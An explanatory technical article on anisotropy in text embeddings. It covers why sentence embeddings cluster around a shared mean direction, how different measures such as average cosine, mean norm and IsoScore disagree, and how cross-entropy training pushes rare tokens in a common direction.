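# Anisotropy in text embedding spaces: why sentence embeddings concentrate around a mean direction

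## What does it mean for text embeddings to be anisotropic?

A text embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a model computes from a sentence or passage. Search engines, document classifiers and clustering tools compare texts by comparing these vectors. Embeddings are anisotropic when they are spread unevenly across the possible directions. In many models, nearly all of them lean towards one shared direction, whatever the text is about, so even unrelated texts receive high similarity scores.

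Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for vectors at right angles, but some embedding models give high scores even to unrelated text. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, compared a sentence about a company's record profits with one about a woman painting on canvas. One of the E5 embedding models gave the pair a score of 0.75, and it gave the single words "armadillo" and "read" 0.79. Another user, in the thread *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, tested gte-large with a query about a person telling their name. "My name is Edward" scored 0.84, and a string of random letters scored 0.79. This user had expected two random sentences to score near 0.

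### From text to vector

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores one learned vector, the token embedding, for each vocabulary item. This vector doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same token embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current embedding models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between positions, so every position ends up with a vector, called the hidden state, that depends on the surrounding text.

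A text of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states in the last layer. Pooling turns them into one vector, the text embedding, and the number of entries in that vector is its dimension, d. Some models average the hidden states, while others keep only the last one or the one at a special marker at the start of the text. According to *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025), multilingual-e5-large-instruct averages them and has d = 1,024, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct keeps the last one and has d = 3,584.

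Most models also scale the text embedding to length one. Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, checked 29 models and found that 28 produced embeddings of unit length. The other produced vectors of length about 4.3.

To compare two vectors u and v, software usually starts from the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

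The length of a vector, ‖u‖, is the square root of u · u. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product if both have length one. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, illustrates it with three hand-made vectors in two dimensions: (1, 0) for "cancer therapy", (0.8, 0.6) for "tumor treatment" and (0, 1) for "weather forecast". The first two have a cosine of 0.8, and the first and third a cosine of 0. Most people have something like this picture in mind when they first look at similarity scores. In it, two near-synonyms score 0.8, but gte-large gave about the same score to random letters.

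### What chance alone would give

Geometry gives a reason to expect unrelated texts to score near 0. Suppose a model assigned every text a random unit vector in d dimensions, with all directions equally likely. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the distribution of the cosine between two such vectors, u and v. Rotating the coordinate system doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The cosine is then v₁, the first entry of v. The squared entries of v add up to 1 because v has length one, and each averages 1/d because all axes are equivalent. Positive and negative values of v₁ are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

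For d = 1,024, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/32, or about 0.03. The distribution is close to normal at high dimensions (*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, 2024), so about 95 percent of random pairs score between −0.06 and 0.06. A score of 0.75 is 24 standard deviations above the mean.

Real text embeddings are not random directions, and a model may effectively use far fewer than d dimensions, but that would not explain why the average score shifts away from 0. If a model spread its vectors evenly over only 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of the scores would grow to 0.14, but their average would stay at 0.

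### The mean vector

Ren and colleagues write each text embedding e as a sum of two parts:

e = μ + ẽ

Here μ is the mean vector, the average of the embeddings over a large and varied collection of texts. They estimate it from 100,000 sentences of English Wikipedia. The remainder ẽ differs from text to text and averages to zero by construction. The length of μ, ‖μ‖, is the mean norm, and μ̂ = μ/‖μ‖, the same vector scaled to length one, is the mean direction. Statisticians who work with directions have long called the mean norm the "mean resultant length". As Kulkarni explains, it equals 1 if all the unit vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

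The mean norm fixes the average similarity exactly. Pick two texts independently, with embeddings μ + ẽ and μ + ẽ′, both of length one. Their cosine is their dot product, which has four terms:

e · e′ = ‖μ‖² + μ · ẽ′ + ẽ · μ + ẽ · ẽ′

The first term is the same for every pair. The other three average to zero, because ẽ and ẽ′ each have mean zero and the two texts are independent. The average cosine between unrelated texts is therefore ‖μ‖². The average cosine between a text and the mean direction is ‖μ‖, because e · μ̂ = ‖μ‖ + ẽ · μ̂ and the last term averages to zero.

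In a finite sample there is a small correction, because the squared mean norm also counts the product of each vector with itself. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), which proves both identities for differences between word vectors, arrives at the equivalent of

‖μ‖² = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · A

where N is the number of vectors and A the average cosine over distinct pairs. With 50 vectors the mean norm comes out at 0.14 even if A is zero, so a small sample can suggest a shared direction where none exists. With 100,000 vectors the floor drops to 0.003.

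Ren and colleagues measured a norm of 0.85 for the mean embedding of multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The average cosine between two texts is then 0.85² ≈ 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. The typical cosine between a text and the mean direction is 0.85, which corresponds to about 32 degrees. Each embedding has a squared length of 1, and μ accounts for 0.72 of it on average. The remaining 0.28 belongs to ẽ, which therefore has a typical length of 0.53 and contains everything that distinguishes one text from another. In such a space, a score of 0.75 for profits and painting is close to the average.

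### A band, not a full cone

Researchers often describe anisotropic embeddings as lying in a narrow cone. In high dimensions, the vectors don't fill this cone the way the word suggests, with most near the middle and fewer towards the edge.

The cosine between a text and the mean direction is 0.85 + ẽ · μ̂, so it varies only with the component of ẽ along μ̂. If ẽ spreads roughly evenly over 1,024 dimensions, that component has a typical size of 0.53/√1,024, or about 0.016. Nearly all texts then have a cosine between 0.82 and 0.88 with the mean direction, which puts them 28 to 35 degrees away from it and leaves practically none close to it.

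Suppose the embeddings lie on a globe with μ̂ pointing to the north pole. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole, so the remainders ẽ lie close to the equatorial plane. Adding μ lifts them all by the same amount, to a parallel at about 58 degrees north. The embeddings form a thin band around that parallel and leave the polar cap empty. Ren and colleagues likewise describe the embeddings as concentrated "near the boundary of the cone". A parallel on an ordinary globe is only a circle, but in 1,024 dimensions it is a sphere of 1,022 dimensions, so texts can still differ from one another in many ways.

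The argument assumes that ẽ has no unusually large variance along μ̂, which would make the band thicker. This assumption looks reasonable for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, since the direction in which ẽ varies most is almost perpendicular to the mean direction.

### Two forms of anisotropy

So far the unevenness has come from a shared mean. There is a second form, and the literature uses the same word for both.

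Text embeddings can be pictured as dots on a sheet of paper, with a cross at the origin. In one drawing, the dots form a round cloud well to the right of the cross. Arrows from the cross to the dots all point right, so every pair of arrows has a high cosine. If the cloud is moved so that its centre is on the cross, the arrows point in every direction. In another drawing, the dots form a long, thin horizontal ellipse already centred on the cross. Most arrows point left or right, and few point up or down. About half the pairs have a cosine near 1 and half near −1, so the average is close to 0. Moving this cloud would not make it round, but squeezing it along its length would.

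In formulas, the shape of the cloud around its centre is the covariance matrix C, the average of ẽẽᵀ. The same average without first subtracting the mean is

average of eeᵀ = C + μμᵀ

and the two terms on the right are the two forms of anisotropy. An isotropic set of vectors has μ = 0 and a C with equal variance in every direction. A real model can fail on either count or on both. The formula also shows why an analysis that skips the subtraction tends to report the mean direction as the main direction of variation: with a large mean norm, μμᵀ swamps C.

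Embeddings can be anisotropic because their mean is far from zero or because their variance is concentrated in a few directions, and a measure that detects one form can miss the other. *IsoScore* (2021) criticizes the average cosine because it reflects the mean however the points spread around it, so data with zero mean look perfectly isotropic even if they form an elongated ellipse. Measures of variance, in turn, can miss a large mean. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses "anisotropy" only for variance concentrated in a few directions. The paper therefore counts E5-large as well spread, with 0.2 percent of the variance in its top coordinate, even though random pairs of texts have an average cosine of 0.70. The language model GPT-2 has both problems, with an average cosine of 0.996 and 41 percent of the variance in a single coordinate.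 To interpret a claim that anisotropy is harmful or harmless, readers therefore need to know which form its author measured.

### Two training objectives

Explanations of what causes anisotropy depend on what a model learns to do. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to lower a loss, a number measuring how badly the model performs its task. Two losses matter most here.

Language models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token, and their loss is the cross-entropy:

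L_CE = −(1/T) Σₜ log [ exp(hₜ · w(yₜ)) / Σᵥ exp(hₜ · w(v)) ]

T is the number of positions where the model makes a prediction, and t indexes them. The vector hₜ is the last-layer hidden state at position t, and yₜ is the token that comes next. The index v runs over the vocabulary, and w(v) is the vector the model uses to score token v. The fraction in brackets is a softmax, which turns the dot products into probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering the loss means raising the score of the correct token relative to all the others. In models with weight tying, w(v) is also the input embedding of token v. BERT and its relatives use the same formula but predict tokens that were masked in the input instead of the next token.

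Developers usually turn such a language model into an embedding model by contrastive training, on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

L_NCE = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(qᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)/τ) ]

B is the number of pairs in a batch, the set of examples that the model processes together. The vectors qᵢ and pᵢ are the embeddings of the two texts in pair i. The index j runs over the second texts of all pairs in the batch, so the sum in the denominator includes the match, pᵢ, and the B − 1 second texts from other pairs. The loss falls as the match's score rises relative to the others.

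The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in cosine similarity affects the weights. The model card *e5 large* gives a value of 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 turns a cosine gap of 0.05, like the one between "My name is Edward" and the random letters, into a gap of 5 in the exponent, so the better match gets about 148 times the weight of the worse one. At a temperature of 1, it would get about 1.05 times the weight.

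## How strongly do real embeddings concentrate, and how is this measured?

Papers measure anisotropy in different ways. The average cosine and the mean norm depend on the shared mean, IsoScore depends only on how variance is distributed around the mean, and the partition-function ratio depends on both. The same model can therefore look almost perfectly isotropic in one paper and extremely anisotropic in another.

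### What each measure depends on

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity, A, between randomly drawn pairs of embeddings. For unit vectors, A equals ‖μ‖², the squared norm of the mean vector, apart from the small-sample correction, so the two measures are equivalent. This equivalence fails when vector lengths vary, because the norm of the mean depends on length and cosine similarity does not. For example, doubling every vector doubles the norm of the mean but leaves every cosine unchanged.

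The partition-function ratio comes from a theory of word vectors. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) models a text as the output of a slowly changing vector c, whose coordinates represent what the text is currently about. At each step, the probability of word w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), where v(w) is the vector of that word. Turning these numbers into probabilities means dividing by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function:

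Z(c) = Σ_w exp(c · v(w))

The paper assumes that word vectors point in all directions equally often, in which case Z(c) is nearly the same for every c of length one. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) made this into a measure: the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, over all c of length one. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly isotropic set and lower for an uneven one. Expanding the exponential shows what it depends on:

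Z(c)/N = 1 + c · μ + ½ cᵀ(C + μμᵀ)c + …

N is the number of vectors, and C is their covariance matrix. The mean first appears in the linear term and the variance in the quadratic term.

Nobody can try every c, so researchers usually evaluate Z only at the eigenvectors of the average of eeᵀ, which are the main directions of the uncentred vectors. When unit vectors have a large mean, each has a component of about ‖μ‖ along the mean direction, so Z is about N·e^‖μ‖ there and about N in the perpendicular directions. The score is therefore roughly e^(−‖μ‖). Even if all the vectors coincide, it falls only to 1/e, or about 0.37, so a score of 0.4 is very low.

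*SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this measure. It trained two LLaMA language models to prefer correct paraphrases so that they would produce better text embeddings. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 for the LLaMA 2 model and from 0.44 to 0.53 for the LLaMA 3 model. If the vectors had length one, the norm of their mean fell from about 0.87 to 0.72 for LLaMA 2 and from about 0.81 to 0.63 for LLaMA 3.

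*IsoScore* starts from the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the centred data along their principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of C. The paper gives a recipe of seven steps, which simplifies to

K = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²  and  IsoScore = (K − 1)/(d − 1)

K measures how many dimensions the cloud effectively occupies. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, K equals k. For a two-dimensional cloud, K is 1.6 when the variances are 3 and 1, and 1.03 when they are 75 and 1. IsoScore runs from 0, for a line, to 1, for a perfectly round cloud.

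Moving the cloud of embeddings does not change its IsoScore. The paper makes this a requirement because it treats isotropy as strictly a property of the covariance matrix. This choice of definition is awkward for anyone who compares texts by cosine, because cosine measures angles from the origin, so the cloud's position affects every cosine score.

The paper also criticizes the partition-function ratio for changing when the data are rotated. A test cloud scored 0.45 before a 120-degree rotation and 0.67 after it. But the eigenvectors rotate with the cloud, so the formula gives e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45 at every angle. A program would get 0.67 if it read the eigenvectors from the rows of a matrix that stores them in columns, so the error is probably in the code and not in the measure.

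### Two clouds in opposite order

Two artificial clouds of vectors in 100 dimensions show how far the measures can disagree. The first is a shifted sphere, with variance 1 in every direction and its centre 20 units from the origin along one axis. The second is an elongated cloud centred on the origin, with variance 401 along that same axis and variance 1 in the other 99 directions. In both clouds, the average squared length of a vector is 500.

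| Measure | Shifted sphere | Centred elongated cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine (0 = isotropic) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean norm, with typical length scaled to 1 (0 = isotropic) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Partition-function ratio, same scaling (1 = isotropic) | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| IsoScore (1 = isotropic) | 1 | 0.006 |

The elongated cloud is more isotropic than the shifted sphere when measured by average cosine, mean norm or partition-function ratio. IsoScore reverses this ranking, giving the shifted sphere a perfect score and the elongated cloud a score close to that of a line.

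*IsoScore* includes a similar test in which every coordinate of the mean of a round ten-dimensional cloud rises from 0 to 20. IsoScore stays at 1 throughout. The average cosine follows m²/(m² + 1), where m is the common coordinate, so it reaches 0.5 at m = 1 and 0.998 at m = 20.

### The first principal direction before and after centring

The two artificial clouds have exactly the same average of eeᵀ because, along the axis, shifting a round cloud by 20 units adds 400 to that matrix, and so does raising the variance from 1 to 401. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data extend furthest, therefore gives the same result for both clouds unless it first subtracts the mean.

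When text embeddings are uncentred and have a large mean norm, their first principal direction is the mean direction, because μμᵀ dominates the covariance C. This is often repeated as if it were true of all text embeddings, but after centring, the largest remaining variance need not lie along μ. Ren and colleagues computed the cosine between the mean direction and the first principal direction for five models, with and without centring.

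| Model | Mean norm | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.07 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 1.000 | 0.51 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.03 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.976 | 0.27 |

Two random directions in 768 or 1,024 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so the centred values for the E5, nomic and BGE models are not far from chance. But the Snowflake model has a cosine of 0.51, which corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees. Its texts therefore vary noticeably along the mean direction, and their band around it is thicker than the E5 model's.

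Even a small mean can dominate an uncentred analysis. In the row for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the mean has a norm of 0.19 and accounts for under 4 percent of the average squared length. That is still about 1.5 times the variance along the first centred direction, because the embeddings' variance is spread over many directions.

### From word vectors to transformers

The first evidence against the assumption that vectors are evenly spread came from word vectors. Skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind many Word2Vec vectors, learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Training moves a word's vector towards the context vectors of words that occur near it (positive examples) and away from those of randomly drawn words (negative examples). Mimno and Thompson (2017) found in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*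 that the word vectors end up in a narrow cone on the opposite side of the origin from the context vectors. The cone's width depended on the ratio of positive to negative examples, and related methods did not necessarily produce a cone. Mimno and Thompson therefore attributed the effect to the training procedure, whereas many had assumed that meaning alone determined a vector's position.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) extended the question to the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2, transformers with twelve layers each, and ELMo, an older recurrent network with two. For each layer, the study averaged the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in sentences from semantic similarity tests. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer. The average also tended to be higher in the higher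 layers of BERT and ELMo, though it was higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters without using context, had an average near 0.

Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent in making vectors depend on context, or at least a by-product of it. The comparison between layers supports this only weakly, because layers differ in many ways besides how they use context. The skip-gram results also show that vectors can form a cone even when they don't change with context.

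Ethayarajh corrected for this concentration by subtracting a baseline, the average cosine between random words in the same layer, from every similarity. If that average is 0, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" means that the model represents them as nearly the same, but if it is 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than random words are on average. The same correction would help anyone who reads raw similarity scores from an embedding model.

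*IsoScore* used 250,000 pairs and reported lower average cosines for such models than earlier studies, which had used as few as 1,000 pairs. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the earlier, higher values, although the paper suggested it as the likely reason. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.03. A later study with 500,000 pairs, described next, again found an average of 0.89 in GPT-2's last layer.

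### A few large coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce these high averages. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging these contributions over random pairs splits A exactly into d parts, one per coordinate. For unit vectors, the part from coordinate i equals the square of the i-th entry of the mean vector μ, so the analysis amounts to checking whether μ has a few very large entries.

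Timkey and van Schijndel took 85,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and compared 500,000 pairs of transformer hidden states, each with 768 coordinates. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 percent of the average cosine similarity.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
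| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% |

In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine, Timkey and van Schijndel found no layer of any model they tested with an average cosine above 0.25. In earlier results, two occurrences of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had seemed no more alike than two random words. With the five coordinates removed, they were clearly more alike than random words in every layer.

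A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises all cosines by about the same amount and mostly preserves their order, but one that also varies strongly from token to token determines which pairs come out as similar. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines before and after removing the coordinates that contributed most to them. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines without the top three coordinates explained only 23 percent of the variance in the original ones. For BERT, the size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports the explained variance after removing one coordinate from layer 11 as 5 percent in the main text and 43 percent in the appendix.

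The large coordinates that dominate cosine matter much less for the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting single coordinates to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. The values of the large coordinates were strongly related to a token's position in the text and to punctuation, so the cosine between raw hidden states can depend more on punctuation than on meaning.

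Timkey and van Schijndel showed that in these models the mean direction lies almost along a coordinate axis. This is a useful clue to its origin, since something in the network must write a large value to the same coordinate for nearly every token. But they went too far in concluding that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a property of the whole space. Rotating the space would spread the large coordinate over all the others and leave every cosine unchanged, so the anisotropy would remain even with no large coordinates.

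The pattern does not hold everywhere, either. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) applied the same split to text embeddings made by averaging each sentence's hidden states. In the eighth layer of the multilingual model XLM-R, the average cosine was 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, however, the average was 0.61, and the seven largest coordinates together contributed only about 0.10. The shared direction in that layer is spread across many coordinates, as it seems to be in E5-large, where Parupudi found no dominant coordinate.

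### Values for embedding models

Most of the figures so far are for language models not trained to embed text. Such training usually lowers the average cosine. In the same multilingual study, an embedding model derived from XLM-R had an average cosine of 0.27 on Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.99 for XLM-R itself.

In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) made a similar comparison on 2,168 invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm. They embedded each invoice with DeBERTa, a language model without embedding training, and with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model about an eighth of its size. DeBERTa's average cosine was between 0.93 and 0.97 when they averaged its hidden states, and above 0.99 when they used only the hidden state of the marker at the start of the text. The embedding model's average cosine was between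 0.28 and 0.50, depending on whether they included the purchased items and whether they labelled each field.

The two models also differed in the second form of anisotropy, variance concentrated in a few directions. When the input included vendor, date, items and price, the embedding model needed 61 of its 384 dimensions to cover 80 percent of the variance. DeBERTa needed 7 of its 768 dimensions with averaging and one with the marker.

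Embedding training does not remove the shared direction, though. In the largest survey of mean norms, Ren and colleagues measured 38 models from 15 organisations on the same 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found norms from 0.19 to 0.86. The table below lists some of them, with the average cosine each norm implies for unit vectors.

| Model | Mean norm | Implied average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 |
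| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| bge-base-en | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| LaBSE-en-ru | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| potion-base-8M | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Twenty of the 38 models have a norm of at least 0.75, but this share can't be generalized to all embedding models, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with norms above 0.5 after noticing that these gained most from their correction. The panel also consists of fairly small open models. It includes no closed commercial models and none built on language models with billions of parameters, so it provides little evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

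Closely related models can have very different mean norms. Further training turned all-MiniLM-L6-v2 into GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and raised the mean norm from 0.19 to 0.82. Between the original bge-base-en and version 1.5, it fell from 0.82 to 0.59. The architecture stayed the same in both cases, so the size of the shared component must depend heavily on training, possibly including the temperature used.

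Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, describe a behaviour of sentence-t5-base that may be related to this concentration. Repeatedly inserting the token "lucrarea" into one of two sentences moves their cosine similarity to about 0.8, close to the average similarity between the model's tokens, whether it was higher or lower before. They found 868 such "sticky" tokens in 40 models.

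### Languages, prompts and kinds of text

If the mean direction is a property of the model, it should stay the same when the texts change. Ren and colleagues tested this on multilingual-e5-large-instruct, using 10,000 sentences from each of ten language editions of Wikipedia, including Chinese, Arabic, Russian and Korean. The mean vector over all ten editions had a norm of 0.843, compared with 0.849 for English alone, and the cosine between the two mean vectors was 0.973, an angle of 13 degrees. English makes up a tenth of the pooled sample, which raises the cosine slightly. The cosine between English and the other nine languages is about 0.967. For this model, most of the shared direction does not depend on the language of the text.

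Prompts had a larger effect. Some embedding models expect an instruction before the text, so Ren and colleagues recomputed the mean with a prompt for web search and with one for classification.

| Input | Mean norm | Angle to the mean without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.849 | – |
| Search prompt | 0.861 | 8° |
| Classification prompt | 0.926 | 30° |

They describe the mean as nearly unchanged across languages and prompts. That fits the search prompt, but the classification prompt turned the mean direction by 30 degrees and raised the implied average cosine from 0.72 to 0.86. A mean vector estimated without the prompt may therefore give the wrong direction to remove from embeddings of prompted text.

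A prompt adds the same words to every text, so we should expect some increase in similarity. Ceccherini and colleagues found a similar effect when they added field labels such as "Vendor Name" and "Price" to every invoice. The average cosine of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rose from 0.28 to 0.50, although the labels contained no information about any particular invoice.

The same model has an implied average cosine of only 0.04 on Wikipedia. Most of the increase to 0.28 must come from the invoices, which resemble one another far more than encyclopedia sentences do. An average cosine therefore depends both on a direction that the model gives to almost any text and on what the texts in the collection have in common. Only a large and varied collection comes close to isolating the model's contribution.

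Ceccherini and colleagues also reported that the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic within each accounting category. They subtracted each category's mean from its invoice embeddings and found an average cosine of 0.003 within categories for the embedding model. But subtracting the mean makes the vectors in a category sum to zero, so their average cosine must be near 0 however they are distributed. To show that the categories are isotropic, they needed to measure how evenly the variance is spread across directions, for example with IsoScore.

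### Token embeddings in large language models

Recent language models learn their input table of token embeddings from trillions of tokens. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the mean norm and the average cosine for the input tables of six such models.

| Model | Weight tying | Average cosine | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | yes | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | 0.13 | 0.35 |
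| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | 0.05 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | no | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Based on the mean norm, Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times more anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B. By average cosine, A, GPT-OSS-120B is the less anisotropic of the two. The measures can disagree because token embeddings do not have length one. If the length of a token's vector is unrelated to its direction, the mean norm is about √A times the typical length. The vectors in GPT-OSS-120B would then have a typical length of about 100, compared with 3 in SmolLM2-135M and 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector is long mainly because all its token vectors are long, even though they point in widely different directions.

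Five of the six token tables are only mildly anisotropic by average cosine, far less than most of the embedding models in the survey. A large shared direction in a modern model's text embeddings therefore need not come directly from its token table.

SmolLM2-135M is the exception, with an average cosine of 0.45. Shravan attributes this to the model's small size and limited training, which may have left its tokens insufficiently differentiated. But randomly initialized embeddings have an average cosine near 0, so training must have moved them in a common direction. Weight tying may contribute. The three small models with weight tying have the highest averages, while DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B, which use separate matrices for embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens, have the lowest. The models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, so this comparison cannot establish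 whether weight tying is responsible.

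## How do rare tokens come to share a direction during training?

At every position in the text, language model training moves the correct token's embedding towards the current hidden state and all other tokens' embeddings away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so its embedding receives nearly the same sequence of small pushes as those of other rare tokens, and they all drift in a similar direction.

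### The gradient for one token

Take a single position with hidden state h and correct next token y. The cross-entropy there is

L = −h · w(y) + log Σᵥ exp(h · w(v))

Its gradient with respect to the vector of a token v is

∂L/∂w(v) = (p(v) − 1[v = y]) h

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to v, and 1[v = y] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent takes a small step of size η against the gradient:

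w(y) ← w(y) + η (1 − p(y)) h

w(v) ← w(v) − η p(v) h, for every other token v

In an example from *Stop Jostling* (2026), a model has to continue "'Don't Worry Be Happy' by" with "Bobby". If the model gives "Bobby" a probability of 0.6, "Bob" 0.3 and "cat" 0.0001, the update adds 0.4η·h to the vector of "Bobby" and subtracts 0.3η·h from that of "Bob". The subtraction from "Bob" is useful, since people often credit the song to Bob Marley. But the update also subtracts 0.0001η·h from the vector of "cat", which is irrelevant to the sentence. Such changes are tiny, but *Stop Jostling* warns that they can degrade the vectors of rare tokens and of tokens from languages with little training text.

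Researchers call this the common enemies effect, because all the incorrect tokens move away from the same hidden state. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the pushes on the incorrect tokens exactly balance the pull on the correct one, so plain gradient descent does not change the average of all the output vectors. The Adam optimizer rescales each token's steps separately, which can upset this balance.

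### Why the pushes outweigh the pulls

At the start of training, a model gives each of its N tokens a probability of about 1/N. If a token v makes up a share f(v) of the text, its average step per position is then

η (f(v) h̄ᵥ − h̄/N)

where h̄ is the average hidden state over all positions and h̄ᵥ the average over positions where v is correct. As long as these two averages are similar, the step is roughly η (f(v) − 1/N) h̄. Tokens with a frequency above 1/N move along the average hidden state, and tokens with a frequency below 1/N move against it. In a vocabulary of 30,000, a token that occurs once in a million positions receives pushes with 33 times the total weight of its pulls.

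Most tokens have a frequency below 1/N because language use is very uneven. In a corpus of CNN news articles split into BERT's tokens, 85 distinct tokens make up half the text. If frequency were inversely proportional to rank, as Zipf's law states, about 91 percent of a 30,000-token vocabulary would be rarer than 1/N. As a result, most of the vocabulary drifts slowly in one direction, while a few frequent tokens move faster in the opposite direction.

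The imbalance shrinks as the model learns. Once the average probability the model gives to a token matches the token's actual frequency, the pushes and pulls have equal total weight. Rare tokens receive far more pushes than pulls throughout training, but the pushes outweigh the pulls in total mainly at the beginning.

### A token that never appears

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave the first detailed theory of this drift in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a translation model with weight tying on English and German sentences. Projected onto two dimensions, its token embeddings formed a narrow wedge, and nearly all pairs had a positive cosine. Word2Vec vectors and the class vectors of a network that recognizes handwritten digits were spread around the origin. The digit network has only ten classes, all about equally common,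 so its contrast with the translation model fits an explanation based on frequency. However, the two networks also differ in many other ways.

The theory starts with a token that is in the vocabulary but never in the training text. Gao and colleagues hold all other parameters fixed, at well-trained values, and vary only this token's vector w. Minimizing the loss then means minimizing

(1/M) Σᵢ log(exp(hᵢ · w) + Cᵢ)

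over the M hidden states hᵢ, where Cᵢ is the sum of exp(hᵢ · w(v)) over all other tokens and is therefore constant. The vector w can only do harm here, by taking probability away from correct tokens.

A uniformly negative direction is a vector u with u · hᵢ < 0 for every hidden state. If one exists, setting w = k·u and increasing k shrinks every exponential towards 0. The loss then approaches its lower bound, (1/M) Σᵢ log Cᵢ, but no finite w reaches it. Any sum of two uniformly negative directions with positive weights is also uniformly negative, so these directions form a convex cone. The cone is the same for all absent tokens.

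A direction u with u · hᵢ < 0 for every hidden state hᵢ exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the hull contains the origin, then Σαᵢhᵢ = 0 for some such weights αᵢ, so Σαᵢ(u · hᵢ) = 0, which is impossible if every u · hᵢ is negative. If it does not, the whole hull lies strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, and u can be the vector perpendicular to that hyperplane that points to the other side.

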